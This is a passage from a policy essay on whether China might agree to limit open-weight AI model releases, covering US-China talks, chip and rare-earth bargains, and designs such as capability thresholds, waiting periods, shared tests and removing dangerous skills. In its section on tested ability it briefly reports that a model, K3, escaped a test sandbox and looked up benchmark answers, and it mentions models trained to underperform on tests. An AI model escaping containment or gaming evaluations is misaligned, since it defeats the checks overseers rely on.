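Other governments might offer China concessions in exchange for agreeing to a limit on open release, most obviously access to the advanced chips that Chinese developers lack. Nobody is publicly making such an offer. The United States, which controls sales of the best chips, promotes open models itself and has kept chips out of its AI talks with China. Earlier bargains over rare earths and chips offer the best clues to how Beijing would respond.

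### Who would make the request

The Trump administration backed open models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The researchers Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper call the plan a resounding endorsement in *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (The Wire China, 2026). The success of Chinese models has since given Washington another reason to support American ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks with China, told Congress in September 2026 that more American open-source AI was key to countering China (Revell, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*, 2026).

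Much of American industry agrees. *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026) reports on a July open letter in which those companies and others argued that restrictions would drive more users to Chinese systems. If the US government took this advice, it could hardly ask China to stop publishing models while American companies kept publishing theirs.

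Washington is acting against Chinese models in ways that don't require Beijing's cooperation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) lists technical defences against distillation, bans on government purchases and support for American competitors. As of October, the administration had not put Chinese developers on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, over distillation. In November, it was considering a rule that would make US companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Officials hoped to discourage reliance on the models without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

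No other group of states has taken up the request. On 9 November 2026, six countries (including France and Canada) and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, but the United States and China did not. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no common limits on risk, according to The Next Web.

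In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI urged the UN Security Council to support shared rules for AI. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed starting with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then building ways for governments to check each other's promises. But Roytburg (2026) notes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that President Trump had told the General Assembly the same week that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

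### Whether open weights have come up in official talks

American officials have put open weights on the agenda, but it is unclear what, if anything, the two governments have said to each other about them. Before Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, US media reported that they would discuss the misuse of open-source tools by "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. Loke and Casper point out that neither government confirmed this.

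After the summit, Bessent said the planned AI dialogue would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to such groups. Taken literally, that aim is incompatible with publishing the weights of a powerful model, though he may have been thinking mainly of theft. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson described the dialogue's purpose much more vaguely, as helping AI contribute to human progress, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* says the Chinese announcement gave no details of the agenda.

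Bessent was more explicit on 16 September, four days before talks in New York. "We expect our discussions to cover both open and closed weight models," he told Curi and Caputo (*U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*, 2026). That is the clearest official statement that open weights were a subject for negotiation, but it described only what he expected before the talks. After the talks, Bessent spoke about reporting AI incidents, and the Chinese readout mentioned only "AI-related issues".

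### What the two sides have agreed

The next table separates what the governments put in writing at their four main meetings of 2026 from what officials only said. The New York entries draw on Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), and the Washington entries draw on The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Shenzhen entries draw on AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

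| Meeting | In writing | Only in officials' remarks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | China's foreign ministry announced an AI dialogue between the governments | Bessent: the talks should keep powerful models from non-state actors | *China-US launch AI dialogue* |
| New York, 20–21 September | Xinhua's readout listed AI among the subjects | Bessent proposed that each side alert the other to AI incidents that affect national security | Stanciuc |
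| Washington, 24 September | A White House fact sheet announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents | Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is"; Xi wanted it always under human control | The Korea Times; Roytburg |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | The military understanding appeared in no written statement, according to Voice of America | Bessent: both leaders agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions; Xi urged coordination on safety, while Trump opposed global rules | AsiaOne; EconoTimes |

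"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general, so the dialogue's title does not mean it covers only future systems. Even the written commitments lack detail. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work.

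In a speech on 10 November, Bessent made the proposal most relevant to open models. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Both have some experience to share. In June the US administration set up a voluntary system for evaluating high-risk models before deployment. China's internet regulator has urged open-model developers to check more carefully for security flaws, and a government-linked think tank has tested 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks.

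Such an exchange could help officials in both countries recognise a dangerous model before its weights are released. However, Bessent proposed only to compare methods. If a Chinese model failed a test, China alone would decide whether its developer could publish it.

None of this has involved trading concessions. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the New York talks excluded export controls on AI chips and the equipment to make them. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened those controls, including on chips that Chinese customers can rent in overseas data centres. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues for keeping bargaining out of the safety talks. It borrows Matt Sheehan's idea of "parallel" action, in which each country adopts a safety measure because it sees the need, whether or not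 the other offers something in return or does the same.

### Why Beijing might accept a deal

Beijing wants better access to chips. Chinese officials objected strongly to U.S. chip controls when the two governments discussed AI risks in May 2024, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Roytburg lists looser controls among Xi's top requests for the Washington summit.

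If Beijing received chips in exchange for closing models, it would also lose less by closing them, because a developer like Moonshot would depend less on other companies to serve its users.

*US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026) reported in July that Beijing was already considering controls on model weights before anyone had offered concessions in return. The export licences Beijing proposed in October would give it a practical way to keep a promise to restrict releases.

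The Ministry of Commerce, which would administer those licences, has used export controls in trade disputes. It also runs China's controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. The export catalogue that the ministry now wants to extend to AI models already covered many rare-earth technologies, as the trade scholar Cui Fan explains in Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*.

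Loke and Casper suggest that shared interests might make large concessions unnecessary. They think an incident involving a powerful open model would provoke a public backlash in both countries and endanger open models in general. If so, a government that valued open models would have its own reason to hold back the few most likely to discredit the rest. They want to begin with a working group of technical experts and leave firm limits for later.

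### Why Beijing might refuse

The Chinese state gives up little by keeping models open, and open models attract users abroad. According to Loke and Casper, Chinese policymakers also value open models because they weaken the effect of the chip controls that Washington might offer to relax. If China closed its models in return for chips and Washington later stopped the sales, Chinese developers would again be short of chips and would have lost some of their foreign users.

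Cui's account of 2025 shows why Beijing might expect that to happen. On 12 May, the two governments agreed in a joint statement in Geneva to cut tariffs. The next day, the US Commerce Department warned companies worldwide against using Huawei's AI chips. After another round of talks in Madrid in September, Washington introduced around 20 new measures against China in less than a month, by Cui's count. Cui advises the Chinese commerce ministry and presents its side of the dispute, but his account is a good guide to the distrust an American offer would meet.

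He also thinks Beijing's priorities changed. In early summer 2025 Beijing seemed to hope that Washington would ease the chip controls, but between July and August it began to give more weight to the security of foreign chips and to protecting China's own chipmakers. If he is right, an offer that would have tempted Beijing in June would have appealed to it less by September.

A deal could also embarrass China in front of the developing countries it is courting. If China stopped sharing its best models so that Chinese companies could have American chips, poorer countries would lose the models and get none of the chips. Pakistan, a founding member of the World AI Cooperation Organization, told the Security Council in September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". China would find it easier to defend a limit to such countries if it were justified by safety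 alone than if China had openly traded it for concessions.

Chinese experts who write about the AI dialogue tend to favour cooperation on specific dangers. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University comes closest to addressing a bargain over openness. She supports work on cyberattacks and protecting critical infrastructure, but warns against using AI security as an "all-purpose justification" for treating open-source models as a security threat. She also says China would not accept risk rules that the United States defined alone. Her objections apply more to a broad limit on open models designed by the United States than to a narrow one drawn up by both countries.

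Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic and prefers to focus on narrow areas where both countries clearly share the risk, such as attacks by non-state actors. In their comments in *China-US launch AI dialogue*, neither she nor Cai proposes trading limits on release for chips. The Chinese foreign ministry has sounded less accommodating. In September it rejected American companies' calls to slow down AI development and warned against "fear-mongering", Curi and Caputo report.

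### Paying for a limit Beijing already wants

Beijing might also accept payment for a restriction that it would have imposed anyway. Let *L* be what Beijing would lose from a limit on release, *S* what it would gain in its own security, and *P* the value it places on a concession. Beijing would accept the deal if

*S* + *P* > *L*

But if *S* is greater than *L*, Beijing has reason to impose the limit without a concession. The concession changes its policy only when *L* is between *S* and *S* + *P*.

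Foreign governments would not know these values. Suppose, for illustration, they thought there was a 40 per cent chance that Beijing would impose the limit regardless, a 20 per cent chance that it would do so only in return for concessions, and a 40 per cent chance that it would refuse. Beijing would then accept an offer of concessions 60 per cent of the time, and in two-thirds of those cases (40 out of 60) it would have imposed the limit without them.

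Offering chips in return for a limit on release might even delay the limit. If Chinese officials were about to stop the release of a model that was good at hacking, the offer would give them a reason to wait. They could wait for long only if the model mostly endangered other countries rather than Chinese banks and power companies.

Offering Beijing concessions could still be worthwhile if they made the limit broader or longer-lasting. Without a deal, Beijing might restrict only models that threatened Chinese systems, and it could quietly drop the restriction a few months later. Another government would get something in return for its concessions if China also agreed to withhold models that threatened software used mainly outside China.

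### What the rare-earth truce shows

The rare-earth dispute shows that Beijing will ease export controls in exchange for concessions. In London in June 2025, China agreed to approve qualified applications to export rare earths, and the United States agreed to remove some of its own restrictions. Cui thinks this was probably the first time Washington had responded in negotiations to China's complaints about American export controls, which the United States had always treated as a national security matter.

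The dispute escalated again on 29 September 2025, when the United States extended its trade restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. Cui writes that this raised the number of affected Chinese entities from just over 1,100 to many thousands. On 9 October, China announced broad new controls on rare earths and other materials, including a similar ownership rule. About three weeks later, the two sides made a deal. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China suspended the October controls, while the United States suspended its ownership rule for a year and cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by 10 percentage points.

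China gave up rather little. Many of the October controls were not due to take effect until November or December, so Beijing received concessions largely for not carrying out a recent threat. It also kept its older controls, from April 2025. The White House said at the time of the deal that new general licences would in effect remove all the controls China had imposed since 2023. Yet the April controls were still tightly restricting exports of some rare earths in May 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *China has agreed to address US concerns over rare earth shortages* (2026).

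The two governments also described their commitments differently. After the May summit, the White House announced that China would address American shortages of yttrium, scandium and other materials, but S&P Global (2026) noted that Beijing's follow-up statements did not mention rare earths. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reports that American officials were still complaining in September that deliveries fell short. A promise about AI models that appeared only in a White House fact sheet would probably lead to similar arguments.

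The rare-earth deal is less helpful for judging whether Beijing would restrict its AI companies. In that deal, China agreed to allow more exports, which suited the Chinese companies that sell rare earths. A deal on open models would require China to limit releases, which would hurt startups that depend on publishing their models.

Washington could copy Beijing's method by threatening a new restriction and then offering to drop it. It might threaten to put Moonshot on the Entity List, for example, unless China limited certain releases. But many American startups use Chinese models and lobbied against a ban last summer, so Beijing might doubt that Washington would carry out the threat.

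### What the H200 licences show

American chips may be a less attractive concession than they seem. On 13 January 2026, the United States formally began considering licences to sell Nvidia's H200, an AI chip one generation behind the company's best, to China. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that Chinese buyers could get just under a million H200s. That was more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make that year. The H200 is also about six times as powerful as the H20, previously the best AI chip Nvidia could legally sell in China.

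Beijing did not rush to import American chips. Tang and Tran describe reports that it approved imports selectively, sometimes on condition that the buyer also bought Chinese chips, and told companies to avoid foreign chips unless they really needed them. In November, Bessent said there had been a "paucity of orders" for the H200 as China tried to build its own supply. He has an interest in making American policy look successful, but his remark fits the earlier reports.

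American conditions may have put off some buyers too. Each chip has to pass through a laboratory in the United States so that the government can collect a 25 per cent tariff, and the seller has to identify who will use it. Shipments to China may not exceed half of the equivalent sales to American customers. An offer of newer chips on easier terms might attract more interest.

The bigger difficulty is that Chinese companies and the state want different things. Developers that have to turn customers away want as many American chips as they can get. Officials want them to have enough to keep up with foreign rivals, but not so many that Chinese chipmakers lose their market. An offer of chips would therefore appeal most to the startups, but the officials who would have to accept it are already rationing American chips.

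Offering chips as the concession could also undermine the purpose of the deal. Tang and Tran expect the H200 to help Chinese companies train better frontier models. If the deal later collapsed, those companies could publish stronger models than they would have built without the chips.

The United States allowed H200 sales unilaterally, without requiring limits on open release, so the decision does not directly test whether Beijing would accept such a trade. It does show that Washington will relax a chip control when it sees an advantage. But Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy, and the new restrictions that month suggest that Washington was unwilling to offer more.

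### What each side could take back

Both precedents involved controls that a government could ease and later restore. If China resumed its rare-earth restrictions, the United States could bring back its ownership rule, and each country would be roughly where it started. A deal on open models would be harder to reverse because nobody can withdraw a model once it is public.

Suppose the United States sold China 250,000 advanced chips every three months in exchange for China withholding every model above an agreed level of capability. If a quarrel over tariffs ended the deal after 18 months, China would keep the 1.5 million chips it had bought. Its developers could also publish all the models they had withheld, perhaps several generations, on the same day.

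The other countries would still have gained 18 months to repair their software. The oldest of the withheld models would probably do less harm by then, because defenders would have fixed many of the flaws it could find. The newest would be as dangerous as if there had never been a deal. A foreign government can therefore obtain only delay from China, and it would be unwise to make concessions in advance for several years of it.

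The trade truce is poorly suited to such a promise. It was first due to expire on 10 November 2026, after a year, and the two sides have extended it by only two months, to January 2027 (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). If a limit on open models were part of the truce, it would come up for renewal along with soybeans and tariffs, and Beijing could ask for larger concessions each time. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they will probably discuss the truce's future.

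China and the United States have made one AI commitment that did not depend on a trade deal. After talks in May 2024, they agreed later that year on the importance of keeping nuclear weapons under human control. Washington still tightened its chip controls that December, so China evidently did not agree in exchange for easier access to chips. Each country had its own reasons to fear a machine starting a nuclear war. China might likewise limit the release of a particularly dangerous model without receiving concessions if its leaders became convinced that the model threatened China too.

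## How an agreement could make room for Chinese open models

China has more reason to join an agreement that allows most of its open releases. Governments could design such an agreement in at least four ways. They could set a level of ability above which developers must keep a model's weights private, or make developers wait some months after a closed model of equal ability appears before releasing a model's weights. They could also agree on common tests and let each state license its own companies, or require developers to remove specified dangerous abilities before publication. Under any of these, Alibaba could keep publishing the small Qwen models that account for most of its downloads.

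According to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV set two conditions for talks on AI rules before the two governments met in September: the United States should distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition, and prove that any rules would also bind American companies. A rule aimed at Chinese models, or at open models regardless of their capabilities, would meet neither condition.

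### A shared capability threshold

Governments would agree on a list of dangerous capabilities and set a threshold for each. A developer could publish any model below those thresholds but could offer a stronger one only through an API. Loke and Casper, writing in The Wire China, suggest that work on shared standards for high-risk open models could eventually lead the two countries to such "red lines". Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of openness, in which a developer must show that a model is safe before publishing it.

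Chinese and Western scientists recommended some broader red lines for AI development at a 2024 meeting in Beijing, one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Their joint statement compared the task to the cooperation that averted nuclear war, Silicon UK reports. But the IDAIS summaries of its four meetings focus on extreme risks and international cooperation and don't mention open weights. It is encouraging that the scientists agree on what nobody should build, but their agreement doesn't establish which models they think developers should be free to publish.

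Chinese companies could keep releasing nearly all their open models at first. But if the threshold stayed fixed while models improved, a larger share of new Chinese models would cross it every year, and in time Chinese companies might be able to release only small or specialised ones. Beijing would have to weigh that loss before signing.

Governments would also have to decide what to measure. The table applies four possible measures to Kimi K3.1 Pro, using the limits in China's draft export rules for the first three.

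| Measure | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Probably below the limit | Outsiders can seldom check it, and efficiency gains erode it |
| Size | Above the limit | A smaller model can be just as dangerous |
| Ranking | Probably in the top ten | It depends on rivals' models and the choice of index |
| Tested ability | Depends on the skill and level chosen | Testers can miss a skill or overestimate it |

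Compute and size are easy to write into a treaty, but better training methods weaken both. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* credits Kimi K3 with about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of Moonshot's previous generation. Suppose a dangerous skill first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, and every later generation brings the same gain. After *n* generations, a developer could reach that skill with

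10²⁶ ÷ 2.5ⁿ

operations. That is 4 × 10²⁵ after one generation and 1.6 × 10²⁵ after two, both well below a limit of 10²⁶. Governments would have to cut the limit by 60 per cent each generation just to keep catching the same skill.

A size limit goes out of date in a similar way, because developers can make a model more capable without adding parameters by training it on more or better data. GLM-5.3 is barely a quarter of K3's size, yet in Z.ai's tests it found software flaws about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5.

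A rule that keeps the ten highest-ranked models closed would keep up with progress, but a model's rank has little to do with how dangerous it is. There will always be a top ten, whether all the models in it are harmless or all are dangerous. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a leading index, so it would probably have to stay closed. Moonshot could publish exactly the same weights once ten better models had appeared, and nobody knows in advance how long that would take.

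Tests of particular skills come closest to measuring what governments care about, but their scores can be too low or too high. A developer might train a model to do badly, or testers might not know how to get the best out of it. A model may also raise its score by cheating. Constantin reports that K3 escaped from a test sandbox, an environment meant to contain it, and looked up a benchmark's answers online.

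Compute is a better measure than test results for an agreement on building models, because governments can count chips before a model is trained but can test the model only afterward. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the scale of training and verify the cap by tracking AI chips. An agreement on publication can use test results, since a model can be tested after it is trained and before it is released.

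### A waiting period

A developer could publish any model, but only a fixed time after the first closed model of equal ability became available. Defenders could use the closed model to repair software during that time.

No government appears to have proposed this exact rule, but others have suggested parts of it. Commey analyses a policy of giving selected defenders a model before the public. Clark reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants American developers to share frontier models with a standards body for up to 30 days before release. Moonshot already follows its own rule comparing open models with closed ones. It aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026).

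A short wait would do China little harm. Chinese open models have recently trailed closed ones by about four months on average, so a three-month wait after the release of a comparable closed model would seldom delay one, and a six-month wait would delay a typical release by about two months. A long wait would hurt the startups most, because a model that is half a year old attracts less attention and fewer outside companies host it.

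The hardest part is deciding when two models are equal. UK AISI compares open models with earlier closed ones using narrow hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty and longer attacks on simulated networks. Clark notes that on the narrow tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came closest to a Claude model released 4.3 months before it. On a simulated network, it got only as far as one released almost seven months before it. Under a six-month wait, Z.ai could have published GLM-5.2 immediately if the network test were used, but would have had to wait another seven weeks if the narrow tasks were used.

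American companies would also control when the waiting period began. If Anthropic gave a model only to selected partners, as it did with Mythos 5, China and the United States could disagree about whether that model had become available. If a Chinese company took the lead, there would be no equal closed model and the waiting period would never start. Starting the waiting period when the developer first sells API access to its own model would solve both problems and treat American and Chinese companies the same way.

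### Common tests and national licences

The design with the most support would have governments agree on how to test models but let each state decide what its own companies may publish. Dario Amodei of Anthropic opposes a ban on open weights but wants mandatory tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks in all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He writes that the tests would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. Hassabis hopes his standards body would be a starting point for international standards.

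China has shown some interest too. The Center for American Progress refers to a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. According to China Daily, 17 Chinese companies have made voluntary safety commitments, and the government's 2025 safety framework sorts AI risks into categories with countermeasures for each. China also has several bodies that could run the tests, including its AI safety institute (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) and the government-linked think tank that tested 15 open coding models.

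China would keep the final say over every release, but it would have to disclose more about its models and perhaps wait a few weeks after training to publish them. Because China would make the final decision, this design guarantees the least. If testers in both countries found that a model could break into a hospital network in three attempts out of ten, American officials might consider that too dangerous and Chinese officials might license it anyway, though the Americans would at least have advance warning.

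The United States would first need to change its testing framework, which the Center for American Progress criticizes for being secret and for exempting Chinese open models. Other countries cannot adopt secret tests, and the exemption means American companies face stricter treatment than their Chinese rivals. Brookings notes that China is also outside the international network of AI safety institutes founded in 2024.

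Mandatory testing also faces resistance in the United States. Fortune (2026) reports that the investor David Sacks says Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences. Amodei replies that many of the rules Anthropic has favoured exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets. An exemption based on training budgets would have the same flaw as a compute threshold, since a developer with efficient methods can train a dangerous model on a small budget.

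Brookings proposes a smaller first step than common tests. The two governments would exchange testing methods, and would discuss limits on release only after they had built some trust. It also warns that China would see pressure to restrict open models as a hidden attempt to hold back its industry.

### Removing dangerous abilities

Developers could also publish even their strongest models if they first removed specified skills. Moonshot's work on K3.1 Pro is the best example. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model became better at hacking during training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in the reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

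Moonshot then measured the effect on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control. Its score fell only from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Maier still suggests asking other developers to publish the same comparison. If they did, governments would learn which methods of removal work.

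Under such an agreement, China would keep its flagship open models but give up some of their performance. Dangerous biological knowledge may be easier to remove than hacking skills, which overlap heavily with ordinary programming. A developer could train a model without detailed material on making viruses more infectious, and few programmers or office workers would notice.

Biology is also where the two countries' interests are closest. In February 2026, American and Chinese experts called for cooperation to stop "non-state actors" from misusing modern biology. NTI, an American non-profit organisation, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association issued their *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation*. A shared list of material to leave out of training would be one way to act on that call. Amodei mentions research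 by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training, which he thinks might make open models safer.

The method fails if users can easily restore the skill. Testers would need to try to restore it before release, by removing the model's refusals and training it for a few days on the missing subject. Otherwise a developer could pass the test by training the model to withhold answers it could still give.

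### What other countries could check

Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a model. Open weights are useful to the public only if people can find them, so a few analysts watching Hugging Face, Alibaba's ModelScope and the main file-sharing networks would soon notice a forbidden release. They could download the weights, count the parameters and run the agreed tests. Loke and Casper consider it a great advantage of open models that researchers anywhere can inspect them without having to trust the developer or its government.

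The drawback is that outsiders can inspect the weights only after publication, when nobody can recall them. Testing through an API gives earlier warning. The American and British institutes published their hacking results for K3 on 23 July 2026, six days after Moonshot launched it and four days before the weights came out. But a developer could offer testers one model and publish another. To prevent this, it could give them the weights along with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the weights file. Anyone could later compute the hash of the published file and check whether it matched.

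It is much harder to check that nobody has leaked or privately shared the weights. An employee could carry K3 out of the building on one hard drive, and Moonshot could send a copy to a Chinese military laboratory or a friendly government over an ordinary internet connection. Satellites and chip counts would reveal neither. Under China's registration rules, officials in Beijing may know about some private transfers abroad, but they have no duty to tell anyone else. Inspectors could review a developer's security and access logs, but China is unlikely to admit foreign inspectors, and a careful thief would avoid leaving a record.

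If the agreement is meant to keep dangerous models from criminals, a private copy in a military laboratory does not defeat that purpose unless the copy leaks. An agreement on publication would not address Amodei's greater fear, that an authoritarian government will secretly train a powerful model for its own army and police. Governments that share this fear would need separate measures, such as the chip controls he supports.

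Blame for a leak would also be hard to assign. If the weights of a withheld Chinese model appeared on a file-sharing site, the company could call it theft, and other governments might be unable to prove otherwise. The agreement could hold each state responsible for leaks from its own companies, whatever the cause. That would give Beijing a reason to enforce good security, but Washington would have to accept the same responsibility for Anthropic and OpenAI.

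### Kimi K3.1 Pro under the four designs

Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and put the weights on Hugging Face on 4 November. The next table shows how an invented but plausible version of each rule would have applied if it had been in force before any model of similar hacking ability became public.

| Design | Rule | Outcome | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared threshold | Weights stay private if the model solves half the tasks in Moonshot's hacking test | Withheld | An independent score; the model's ability in biology |
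| Waiting period | Three months after the first closed model of equal general ability | Delayed to about 1 December | Which closed model it equals in hacking |
| Common tests | 30 days of testing from the API launch, then a Chinese decision | Released, about 22 November | What Chinese officials would consider too dangerous |
| Removal | The developer cuts hacking material and publishes the effect | Altered, then released on 4 November | How cheaply users could restore the skill |

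These outcomes depend heavily on how the rules are written. The date for the waiting period comes from Raschka's index, on which K3.1 Pro matched a Claude model released 64 days before K3.1 Pro's weights. A six-month wait would move the date to about 1 March 2027. A three-month wait based on hacking ability alone might not delay the model, because Moonshot says it still trails closed models that have been public for at least that long. A stricter removal rule, requiring a score no higher than K3's 33.3 per cent, would force Moonshot to remove far more or withhold the weights.

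An agreement's starting date matters most for the threshold. If governments had signed one after DeepSeek published V4.1-Flash, which scored slightly higher than K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's test, holding back K3.1 Pro would have protected hardly anyone. A threshold is useful only if it is above the capability of models people can already download, and every strong open release raises that minimum.

### Whether a delay only postpones the danger

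A rule that allows the release of every model below the frontier will allow the release of today's most dangerous models once better ones exist. A model that can shut down a power company will still be able to do so after a newer model surpasses it. This objection applies fully to a waiting period and to a threshold that rises with the frontier. A fixed threshold avoids it in principle, although it restricts open developers more as time passes.

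The usual reply is that defenders can use the time. UK AISI draws a similar lesson from its own measurements, Clark reports, warning that defenders have a "short window to prepare" before today's best hacking abilities spread. Whether a window is long enough depends on how quickly people can build the defence. In Commey's model, defenders have to finish before sophisticated attackers get the capability some other way and before the public release. The chance that they do is

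*μ*/(*μ* + *a*) × [1 − e^(−(*μ* + *a*)*τ*)]

where *μ* is the rate at which defenders finish, *a* is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and *τ* is the length of the window in years. The next table reuses two illustrative rates from the earlier example, 2.5 a year for software defences and 0.30 a year for attackers without Chinese releases. It also assumes that biological defences take three years on average.

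| Length of the window | Chance that software defences are ready | Chance that biological defences are ready |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45% | 8% |
| 6 months | 67% | 14% |
| 12 months | 84% | 25% |

Even a short delay can do a lot of good for software, and extending it from three months to six helps considerably. But the objection is largely right for biology. Amodei worries that a capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case, as vaccines did during the pandemic. A delay of a few months would still leave nearly everyone unprotected.

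Hacking and biological weapons therefore call for different rules. For models that could help hackers, a waiting period before release would suit, with early access for the companies and volunteers who maintain important software. For models that could help someone make biological weapons, governments would do better to set a threshold that stays fixed as the best models improve, and to have developers remove the relevant knowledge so that they can still publish the rest of the model. These rules would let China keep most of its open releases, and the strictest would address a danger that threatens China as much as anyone.

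### If China stays outside

Other countries may have to treat Chinese open releases as events they can prepare for but cannot stop. Intelligence agencies have begun to do this for hacking. According to Lawfare, the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, no longer believe that anyone can limit AI's offensive skills to benign users, and want organisations to prepare.

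Planning could start when a closed model first shows a dangerous skill. If recent trends hold, an open model with the same skill would follow about four months later, possibly sooner. Governments could set deadlines well before then for repairing hospital, bank and power-grid software, and give the people doing the repairs early access to the closed model. When a Chinese company put a strong new model on its API, testers would have perhaps ten days to examine it before the weights came out. That would be enough time to warn the organisations most at risk, though not to fix much.

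Governments would need defences against biological attack that work whichever model the attacker uses. They could watch for unusual outbreaks, prepare vaccine factories, and require companies that make DNA to check their customers and orders. These measures take years, so governments would have to begin before any open model could help carry out an attack.

The United States could also compete with Chinese models on safety. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants it to make safer open-weight models a national priority. Businesses might well choose these models, particularly if they were also cheap and capable. Criminals would still download whichever model served them best, so safer American models would do much more to improve ordinary use than to reduce deliberate misuse.

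A coalition without China could still publish its methods for removing dangerous skills from models, along with its tests, minus the parts that would teach someone to do harm. Chinese developers could use both even if their government didn't sign an agreement. Moonshot and Z.ai have already delayed or altered models on their own initiative, and a company that wanted to do the same would then have a standard to meet.
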